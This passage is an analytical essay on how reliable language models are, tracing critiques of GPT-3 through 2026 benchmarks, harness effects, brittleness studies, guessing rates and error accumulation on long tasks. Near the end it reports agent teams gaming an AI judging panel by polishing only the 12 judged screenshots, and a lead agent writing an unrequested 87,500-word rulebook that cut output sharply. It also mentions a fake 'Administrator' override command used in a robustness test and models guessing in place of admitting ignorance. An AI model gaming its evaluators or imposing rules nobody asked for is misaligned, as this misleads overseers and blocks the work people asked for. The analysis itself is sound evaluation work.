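The arithmetic scores are odd because a child who has learned to add two-digit numbers on paper can add five-digit ones by the same method, only more slowly. GPT-3 apparently had not memorised the answers, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. Many of its mistakes came from not carrying a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation but making errors along the way.

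GPT-3's abilities were also uneven in other ways, a pattern now called jaggedness. It beat the average college applicant at analogies but could not reverse the letters of a word, partly because it received text as tokens rather than letters. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it struggled with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" They also could not tell whether it learned a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognised one it had met in training.

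The paper showed that size mattered a great deal. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, got them all right. But the team, which included Dario Amodei, warned that making such models bigger would probably not be enough. They suggested adding images, learning from human preferences and reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results. Developers later did all three.

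### 157 runs in August 2020

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the most famous criticism, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review. They concluded that GPT-3 was "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and not a reliable interpreter of the world. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 runs and marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that used a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled sensibly, without keeping a record. The list also included near-duplicates. They called the totals "essentially meaningless", and they were right, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many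 successes they discarded. The runs can still show that certain failures happened.

Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings. The main difference was the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token. The model gives each possible token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T)

where the sum covers the scores z′ of all possible tokens. As the temperature T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, so in practice "temperature 0" means always taking the likeliest one. At the other setting, T was 0.7 and the software drew tokens at random from the likelier candidates, with a penalty for repetition. A prompt could therefore fail at one setting and succeed at the other.

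In Marcus and Davis's best-known example, GPT-3 had to continue a story. You pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell it. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. Marcus and Davis also tried the story with bleach.

| Added to the cranberry juice | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | You are in hospital (success) | You take two big gulps and it tastes OK (flawed) |
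| Grape juice | You are dead (failure) | It tastes a little funny, and your brother's look makes you stop (failure) |

The grape juice results come from a second attempt. In the first, the prompt was missing the word "juice" after "cranberry". GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died when its temperature setting was 0, and that the drinker fell very ill a few days later when it was 0.7.

Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 had produced the death because similar phrases about being thirsty and drinking something often come before a death. Their full list of tests supports this explanation. At temperature 0, they also tried suntan lotion and lubricant as the drink, and in both stories the drinker ended up in hospital. A program that gave every version of the story a bad ending would have passed three of these four tests, so GPT-3's successes are also weak evidence of understanding.

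The failure at 0.7 is less clear. Marcus and Davis objected that the brother had no reason to look concerned, but a novelist could easily invent one.

### Did the prompts suit the model?

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, not to answer questions truthfully. A writer who mentions that a character can't smell a drink is usually preparing the reader for poison, so a sinister ending is a reasonable guess about the story, though a poor prediction of what drinking juice would do. This also makes some of the marking harsh. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

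Marcus and Davis expected this objection. They presented the grape juice story as a quiz, explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and offered two answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture." They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

That is a good argument against relying on GPT-3, but a weaker one for their larger claim that the model had no sense at all of how words relate to the world. On the other hand, random guessing would have got the quiz right half the time. A better test would have asked the same questions about bleach, suntan lotion and a dozen harmless drinks.

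The full list also weakens two of the six examples in the article. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 at temperature 0 suggested sawing the door in half. At 0.7 it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In the other, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3's continuation at 0.7 changed the subject to the Cremation Association of North America. The run at temperature 0 was a success. The article printed the failure in both cases. A user would still be right to distrust a model that gives good and bad answers to the same prompt, but this inconsistency makes the model unreliable and does not show that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

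### Alexander's bet and Marcus's answer

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that failures of this kind were weak evidence of what future models could do. He described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails at something easy and a bigger model then does it without trouble. Alexander tried nine prompts that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had failed in Marcus's earlier tests. A later version of GPT-3 passed between five and seven, depending on how strictly one marked them. It also scored 4.5 out of 6 on the examples from the MIT Technology Review article, where it now proposed removing the table's legs, for instance. Alexander added that none of this proved that such models could ever equal people.

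Marcus accepted that particular examples had improved, but replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the general problem, the lack of a model of the world, remained. He added that developers might even have put his published examples in the training data. Davis had meanwhile rerun the whole set on the newer version and found fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but also some prompts on which it did worse than before. Alexander could not have noticed these declines because he had retested only the failures.

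Rerunning only the failures is a serious flaw in Alexander's comparison. If a model gets each prompt right half the time, at random, it will pass about half of its failed prompts on a rerun even though it hasn't changed. Two of Alexander's four clear successes on the second set, the table and the cigarette, were prompts that the original GPT-3 had already passed once each.

Alexander made the bet with a reader called Vitor, not with Marcus, and it was about image generators. Those available at the time could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Vitor thought that fixing this would take a real model of the world. They bet $100 on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, the best available model produced at least one exactly correct image for at least three of the prompts.

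Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that he declared victory after only three months, but outside evaluators credited him with just one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they credited DALL-E 3 with two. On the final day of the bet, ChatGPT 4o got all five right, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won. The same model still made mistakes when he asked for a more complicated picture with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key.

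In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that it showed a general mastery of combining parts into wholes. He asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Alexander was right about what he bet on, and Vitor was wrong that the problem was out of reach. But the terms required only that some model succeed, and developers also changed their methods in those three years, so the result does not show that greater size was the cause. Marcus was right that success on five public prompts is a poor measure of a general ability. His half-dozen counterexamples are also a poor measure, because he went looking for them.

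### Familiar puzzles with small changes

Psychologists have a better way to separate reasoning from memory, by systematically changing a familiar problem. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) began by testing the model on 12 classic puzzles at temperature 0. GPT-3 solved six and made the usual human mistake on the other six. However, the puzzles are famous, so the answers and the usual mistakes were probably in its training data.

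Binz and Schulz then altered some of the puzzles. One puzzle shows four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only those cards could break the rule. GPT-3 got this right, which most people do not. When Binz and Schulz changed the order of the cards to 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Another puzzle describes a city in which 15% of cabs are blue and 85% are green. Binz and Schulz changed the question to ask how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, and GPT-3 answered 20%.

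These are good examples of brittleness, meaning failure caused by small changes that would not trouble a competent person. One of the changes makes a less fair test. Binz and Schulz altered a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball so that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat. GPT-3 gave the usual wrong answer for the ball, but many people would also assume a misprint and answer the original puzzle.

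The two psychologists also generated new problems by computer that GPT-3 could not have memorised. On more than 13,000 problems, it chose between gambles better than chance but not as well as people. In a game with two slot machines of unknown value, it did slightly better than people overall. Unlike people, it did not deliberately try the less familiar machine when it had many turns left to use what it learned.

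GPT-3 did worst on cause and effect. Binz and Schulz told it which of three substances, A, B and C, each of 20 wine casks contained. They also told it either that A produces both B and C, or that B produces A, which produces C. Then they asked how many of 20 new casks would contain C if someone found B in them, or if someone added B by hand.

If A produces both of the others, finding B suggests that A is present and therefore that C is too. Adding B by hand reveals nothing about A. In the notation of causal inference, where do(B) means that someone has put B there:

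- A produces B and C: P(C | do(B)) = P(C), but P(C | B) is higher
- B produces A, which produces C: P(C | do(B)) = P(C | B)

People treat the two cases differently, but GPT-3 gave the same predictions for both. Binz and Schulz therefore thought that the answers it got right in the first case were probably right by accident. This gave Zysman and Nitzberg's claim that AI could not reason about causes better support than it had when they made it in 2020, though the result covered only one model and one way of asking.

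### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A few months later, another team of psychologists, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They compared text-davinci-003 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on number puzzles they had invented, so the model could not have seen them before. The puzzles used the same rules as Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test. The model beat the students' average on every type of puzzle, although the best student got everything right.

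The tests also used letter strings. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Harder versions reversed the order, doubled the letters or inserted distractions. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so if the students had solved half the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%.

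The students did clearly better than GPT-3 at spotting which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. The model also failed a task that psychologists had given to children, which was to use household objects to move gumballs to a bowl out of reach. It could match the parts of the problem to those of a helpful story about a genie, but the devices it proposed made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed this to weak physical reasoning. They also found that the model's letter-string scores fell when they left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern", but stayed within the range of the students' scores.

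The letter-string problems were the most disputed because the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data. *Response* (2023) reports tests of GPT-3 and people on strings with larger gaps between letters and on unfamiliar alphabets. It concludes that the results might not support the claim that GPT-3 could reason about new problems without examples.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went further by rearranging between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols, and giving the problems to people and to several GPT models. Suppose b and m swap places, so that the alphabet begins a m c d and l comes just before b. If a m c becomes a m d, then j k l should become j k b. A system that has learned only the usual order will answer j k m. Lewis and Mitchell also checked separately whether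 the test-taker had understood the new alphabet.

The models did worse on the rearranged alphabets. Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, confirmed the drop but attributed it to trouble with counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models did badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed at roughly human level.

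This is a plausible defence of GPT-4. It applies less to GPT-3, which had no such tool and may have had other weaknesses. It also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or, as Burnell and colleagues propose, the whole system with its tools. A company that bought the model without the tool would still have got the errors, whatever their cause.

### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reports that models answered more accurately when the tester added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, with no solved examples. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems.

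The sentence helps, even though it contains no information about the problems, because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If the model has to give the answer to 6 + (4 × 8) immediately, it must do both steps within that limit. If it first writes that 4 × 8 is 32, the 32 becomes part of its input, and it only has to add 6. When Brown and colleagues asked the original GPT-3 for immediate answers to sums of this kind, it got 21.3% right.

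The exact wording mattered, as tests of the same model on MultiArith show in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022).

| Sentence added before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| A longer version found by a computer search | 82.0% |

The same model, with the same parameters, produced all four scores. It could already score 82.0% when it scored 17.7%, so the low score reflected how the questions were asked as much as the model's ability. A tester who had stopped at the first row would have wrongly concluded that the model could hardly do such problems.

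A model can have an ability and fail to show it on a test. A high score on new problems is good evidence that a model has an ability, provided the prompt does not give the answers away. A low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better prompt. That evidence becomes stronger when many different prompts, worked examples and tools have all failed.

Even when the longer sentence prompted it to work step by step, the model got 57% of the GSM8K problems wrong. Marcus describes how Davis made the method fail on his first try by asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that someone would have to bury the cow, that a new one would take nine months to be born, and that the cow would therefore be alive again in nine months. Working in steps gave the model room to calculate, but it did not stop the model from accepting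 the false premise that a dead cow could come back to life.

### What a legislator could have concluded in 2020

The safest conclusion in 2020 was that nobody should let GPT-3 make important decisions unsupervised. The grape juice example was enough to justify this, even though Marcus and Davis tested selectively, because a hospital needs assurance that a system will not make such mistakes, and nobody could offer it. It did not matter whether GPT-3 lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, since a patient who gets bad advice is no better off if a different wording of the question would have produced good advice. For the same reason, a regulator was right to want tests of the finished product, with questions worded as patients and nurses would ask them.

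It was much less reasonable to conclude that language models could not reason and that lawmakers could therefore ignore general AI. The evidence concerned one model, and OpenAI's paper showed that some limits had shifted sharply as models grew. It also listed other ways to improve such models that nobody had yet tried at that scale. A legislator in 2020 could not have known that a successor would be solving research-level mathematics problems six years later. But a law meant to last ten years should have allowed for the possibility, for example by requiring officials to repeat the tests on each major model. It would also have been unjustified to feel confident that size alone would solve everything, and OpenAI's researchers did not.

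GPT-3 could be useful to propagandists despite its poor reasoning. When Brown and colleagues asked people to distinguish real news articles of about 200 words from ones that GPT-3 had written, participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The team noted that a person would still have to filter the output of a disinformation program that was incoherent 1% of the time, which would limit its scale. But the need for filtering only makes disinformation more costly to produce and doesn't prevent it.

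The worst mistake would have been to treat a failed prompt as proof that a model lacked a dangerous ability. For a model that gives advice, the regulator needs to know how often it fails in ordinary use, but for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the regulator needs to know the best result a determined user could get. A few plain questions will not reveal that, so an inspector would have to try many prompts, let the model work in steps and give it tools. The inspector would also have to test the model again later, because a new way of prompting can make it more capable without changing its parameters.

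## How reliable the models of 2026 are

In 2020 GPT-3 got about nine out of ten five-digit additions wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That same week OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned short routes between the corners of high-dimensional shapes. It passed Lean too, as Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

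The proofs show that language models can carry out long chains of exact reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the models are reliable. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a mathematician can let a model fail a thousand times and publish the one attempt that passes. A hospital has no program that can check a diagnosis in this way, so it has to consider how often the model is wrong.

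### The same model with and without its memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a route to it. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games solved. Earlier in 2026 the best models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

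ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for the newer model. The two sets differ in the harness used, which is the software that sends requests to the model and carries out its replies.

| Reasoning effort | Model keeps only its own notes | Software also keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
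| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model retains nothing between requests except what the software sends back to it. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Astra could carry forward notes it wrote, often in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2". In the other set-up, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed the history when it got too long. Preserving the reasoning mattered far more than how much reasoning the model did. At maximum effort, the set-up that preserved it cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the standard one.

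OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

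OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. That figure fairly describes what the product can do, but a buyer could easily take it to describe the model alone. ARC Prize prefers to test every model in the same plain set-up because this allows comparisons between companies, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. It now publishes both results. It doesn't call Astra AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The result is still remarkable within those limits, as Astra at maximum effort, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

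Because of this gap, a certificate for "GPT-6 Astra" would be nearly meaningless to a regulator without a description of the software around it. OpenAI advises programmers to retain reasoning and to avoid its older interface, but a hospital's contractor may not have read the advice. The hospital would then have a much less capable system than the one advertised, even though the model was the same. A customer could also bring out dangerous abilities by changing two settings that an inspector had left alone.

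### Rewording and typing errors

Studies of brittleness take months, so most describe models that the leading companies have already replaced. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) appeared in October 2026, but the commercial models it tested were GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and allowed only a letter as the answer to multiple-choice questions. Either model might do better with more time to think.

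The team, most of them at Meta, altered the questions without changing the correct answers. They added typing errors and odd spacing, padded questions with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted irrelevant additions such as emotional phrases, and had another model paraphrase the text. Human and automated checks of a sample found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

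| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in words or spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added phrases or personas | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop in score under the worst change of its kind, averaged over six tests, so a typical change does less harm. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, matches the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so it is not a measure of the best systems. Still, a loss of six to nine points from messy typing is a serious weakness in a product people use by typing.

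Romanou and colleagues also separate questions that a model finds hard from questions on which it is inconsistent. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose two models both score 80%, so each has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. One gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right however the tester words them, so all the variance is between questions. The other gets each question right in 80% of the question's wordings, so all the variance is within questions. Narayanan thinks inconsistency like the second model's makes an agent hard to use unsupervised.

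For the two commercial models, at least a quarter of the variance was between versions of the same question, and for most of the open models it was about half. Each version was run only once, so some of this inconsistency may be random variation that would have appeared even with identical wording. Both kinds of inconsistency are a problem for users.

Typing errors also reduce the accuracy of a newer model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model that OpenAI has since surpassed. They put one typing error in 10% of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. With neighbouring-key errors, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning.

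Surprisingly, reasoning made the model more fragile. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model carries an early misreading through a long chain of reasoning instead of correcting it. They may be right, but they gave GPT-5.4 only 100 problems per test, and in one case its accuracy rose by three points after they added errors, which shows how much chance can affect the scores. In *Brittlebench*, step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 slightly, cutting its average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38.

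The mechanism is clearer in the smaller open models, whose internal workings researchers can examine. A misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, and the model misreads them and gives them too much attention. Adding "um" or "you know" does almost no harm, because those tokens are familiar. When the team damaged the relevant part of a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by 21 points, compared with 2.5 when they damaged an irrelevant sentence.

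Some of these failures are not brittleness, because a competent person would also get the wrong answer if someone typed 84 apples instead of 48. Zhu and colleagues found that the open models failed on 77% of the problems they had previously solved when an error changed a number, and on 33% when it did not. A test of GPT-5.4 that left numbers unchanged would probably show a smaller loss on mathematics. It would also be more useful to a regulator, because a hospital should deal with mistyped drug doses whether a person or a machine reads them.

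### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested how models behave when something is wrong with the request. The models were already old at publication. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-mini dated from 2025, and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. The study turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variations and looked for each model's collapse point, the mildest level of disturbance at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its normal score.

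Stronger models handled paraphrases, odd formatting and irrelevant sentences well. All four models collapsed when the problem contained conflicting instructions, which had five levels, from a polite hint at the wrong operation to a false command from an "Administrator" to override the task. The two strongest models collapsed only at the highest level, and GPT-4o-mini at the second. The scoring is a little harsh, because the false command arrived in the same message as the real question, and it was reasonable to be unsure which one the user meant. But an agent that reads web pages and emails has to deal with the same confusion, because it will meet text that strangers wrote to mislead it.

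Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. When essential information was missing, the models noticed 92–95% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models noticed only 7–8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic, much as GPT-3 had with Sally's dead cow. The instruction to return a number may have discouraged objections, but the models readily objected to missing information under the same prompt. Phi-4-mini, by far the weakest at ordinary problems, noticed 47% of the impossible ones. At least in these models, being better at solving problems evidently doesn't mean being more likely to question them. It would take testing to know whether GPT-6 Astra behaves the same way.

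### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The evidence on guessing is more recent. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience and reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In November 2026 the rate at maximum effort was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. A late October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

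A low rate does not mean that a model knows more, since a model that refused every question would score zero. Suppose one model knows 80% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, so that it gives a false answer to about 12% of all questions. A second model that knows only 50% but guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest gives a false answer to between 5% and 6%. A pharmacist might prefer the second model because it gives fewer false answers, even though it leaves far more questions unanswered.

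The spread from 4% to 59% among leading models of the same season suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable in language models. Developers can train for it or against it, but users may avoid a model that often responds "I don't know". A rule requiring companies to publish the rate would cost little and make sense whether or not anyone thinks these systems are close to AGI.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

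The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects rather than school problems or trivia. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

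| Published | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The summer figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By the summer, the Center had also improved the harness, the software around the models, so part of the rise is due to the harness, as it was in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

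The score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, so plans made in late 2025 on the assumption that AI could hardly do freelance work would already be outdated. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five. If a client gave it all 240 projects, someone would have to check every result, which for some kinds of work takes nearly as long as doing it.

### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

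Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had early access to Fable 5.2 and looked for areas where it still fell behind people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or jagged AGI, by this limited standard.

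Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, and he could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first try. Mollick also told it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before bidding opened. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had written it. He stopped before the business began trading, so the test covered planning but not the harder work of dealing with customers.

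The weaknesses were in taste and judgement. Mollick asked Fable for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems with great confidence, without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but did not find any of them itself.

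Mollick's conclusion that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations seems too generous for current models in general, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer. His own projects used extra agents to check facts, which may have removed many such errors before he saw them. His account also reflects the experience of one skilled user who chose the tasks and judged most of the results. It is still useful because it describes a kind of failure that a test with an answer key would miss.

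### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step has to succeed, and that each one succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance that the first two both succeed is p × p, the chance for three is p × p × p, and for the whole task it is

P(success) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish correctly about 90% of the time. An improvement that would barely show on a test of single steps therefore more than doubles the model's success rate on the whole task.

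The formula may help explain the sudden rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. If every project had 100 equal steps, an increase in p from 96.4% to 99.1% would raise the score from 2.5% to 41.3%. Real projects are not so uniform, but forecasters should expect similar jumps when p is already high.

Measurements of task length allow a rough check on the formula. Huxiu reported that GPT-6 Astra had a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks and an 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks. Twelve hours is about 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, so if the number of steps grew in proportion, the success rate at 12 hours should be 0.8 to the power of 10.3, or about 10%, which is a fifth of the reported rate.

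One explanation is that Astra corrects some of its own mistakes. Another is that tasks of the same length differ greatly, so Astra fails at some short ones and completes some very long ones. Both are probably true. The second matters more to an employer, because it means that limiting Astra to short tasks will not make it dependable.

Human supervision can make models reliable on longer tasks. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". This is compatible with a time horizon of 70 minutes at 80% reliability, because a person who checks the work along the way stops errors from accumulating. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p = 99%, and a 100-step task is split into ten equal parts. Each part then succeeds about 90% of the time. If a supervisor catches every failed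 part and has the model redo it, the model has to repeat about one part on average to complete the whole task. This only works if the supervisor can recognise a failed part and keeps checking.

### When models check their own work

Developers would like the model to do the supervising too. Let c be the share of errors that a checker catches and corrects. The formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

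If a model gets each step right 99% of the time (p) and a checker catches and fixes 90% of its errors (c), the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes that the checker never damages correct work and is equally likely to catch every error. Both assumptions may fail when a model checks its own work.

If the model misinterprets the task, it will probably do so again when checking the work. Suppose one error in five is of this kind, and the checker catches none of these but still catches 90% of the others. The chance of success is then about 76%. Most of the remaining failures are misinterpretations, which may be the hardest for a person to spot because the work looks finished and consistent.

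Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts helps less when the attempts share mistakes. If three independent attempts are each right 80% of the time, and the right answers agree, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and the unanimous result will give the user false confidence.

Errors can also be correlated within a task, which makes complete success more common for the same average success per step. In an extreme case, a model might get every step right in 99% of tasks and every step wrong in the other 1%. Its average success per step would still be 99%, but it would finish 99% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Failures are harder to catch, however, when the checker tends to make the same errors as the worker.

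Checks work best when they depend on something outside the model. The clearest case is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reports that a thousand Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with hardly any human help. Anthropic's first attempt had taken 11 days and needed guidance from researchers. In some of the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote a small program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This comparison could reveal its mistakes more easily than its own judgment could.

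Checks without such an anchor can make results worse. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repair misspelt passages before answering questions about them, its accuracy on one test fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote content that the questions depended on. That model is small and old, but Fable 5.2 showed a more sophisticated version of the problem in another of Mollick's projects.

Mollick had Fable 5.2 lead teams of agents that built three-dimensional worlds out of code, and they made 328 in two days. The quality varied, and three teams had separately made a whirlwind of animals, so he told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. The agents decided to accept a new version of a world only if a panel of AI judges voted it better than the old one in 12 test screenshots. The teams soon learned to improve only those 12 views. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter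 rules, then added another rule for every new problem. Within 12 days it had a manual of 204 sections and 87,500 words that nobody had requested, and approving a new world took about a day.

Output had fallen from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. It recovered to more than 30 after Mollick told Fable to set up a separate team to review the process. According to 新智元, the agents in this and other projects checked the work constantly, but each checker only found faults and added fixes. None checked whether the work had become too long or too dull. A research paper grew to 182 pages in the same way.

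The agents may have had an excellent c in the formula for the faults they were looking for, but they lacked a check on whether the goal still made sense, and more judges of the same kind would not have added one. Mollick's vague instruction was partly to blame. Human organisations also produce pointless manuals, but a company that hires people can expect some of them to complain.

### Broad systems that make mistakes

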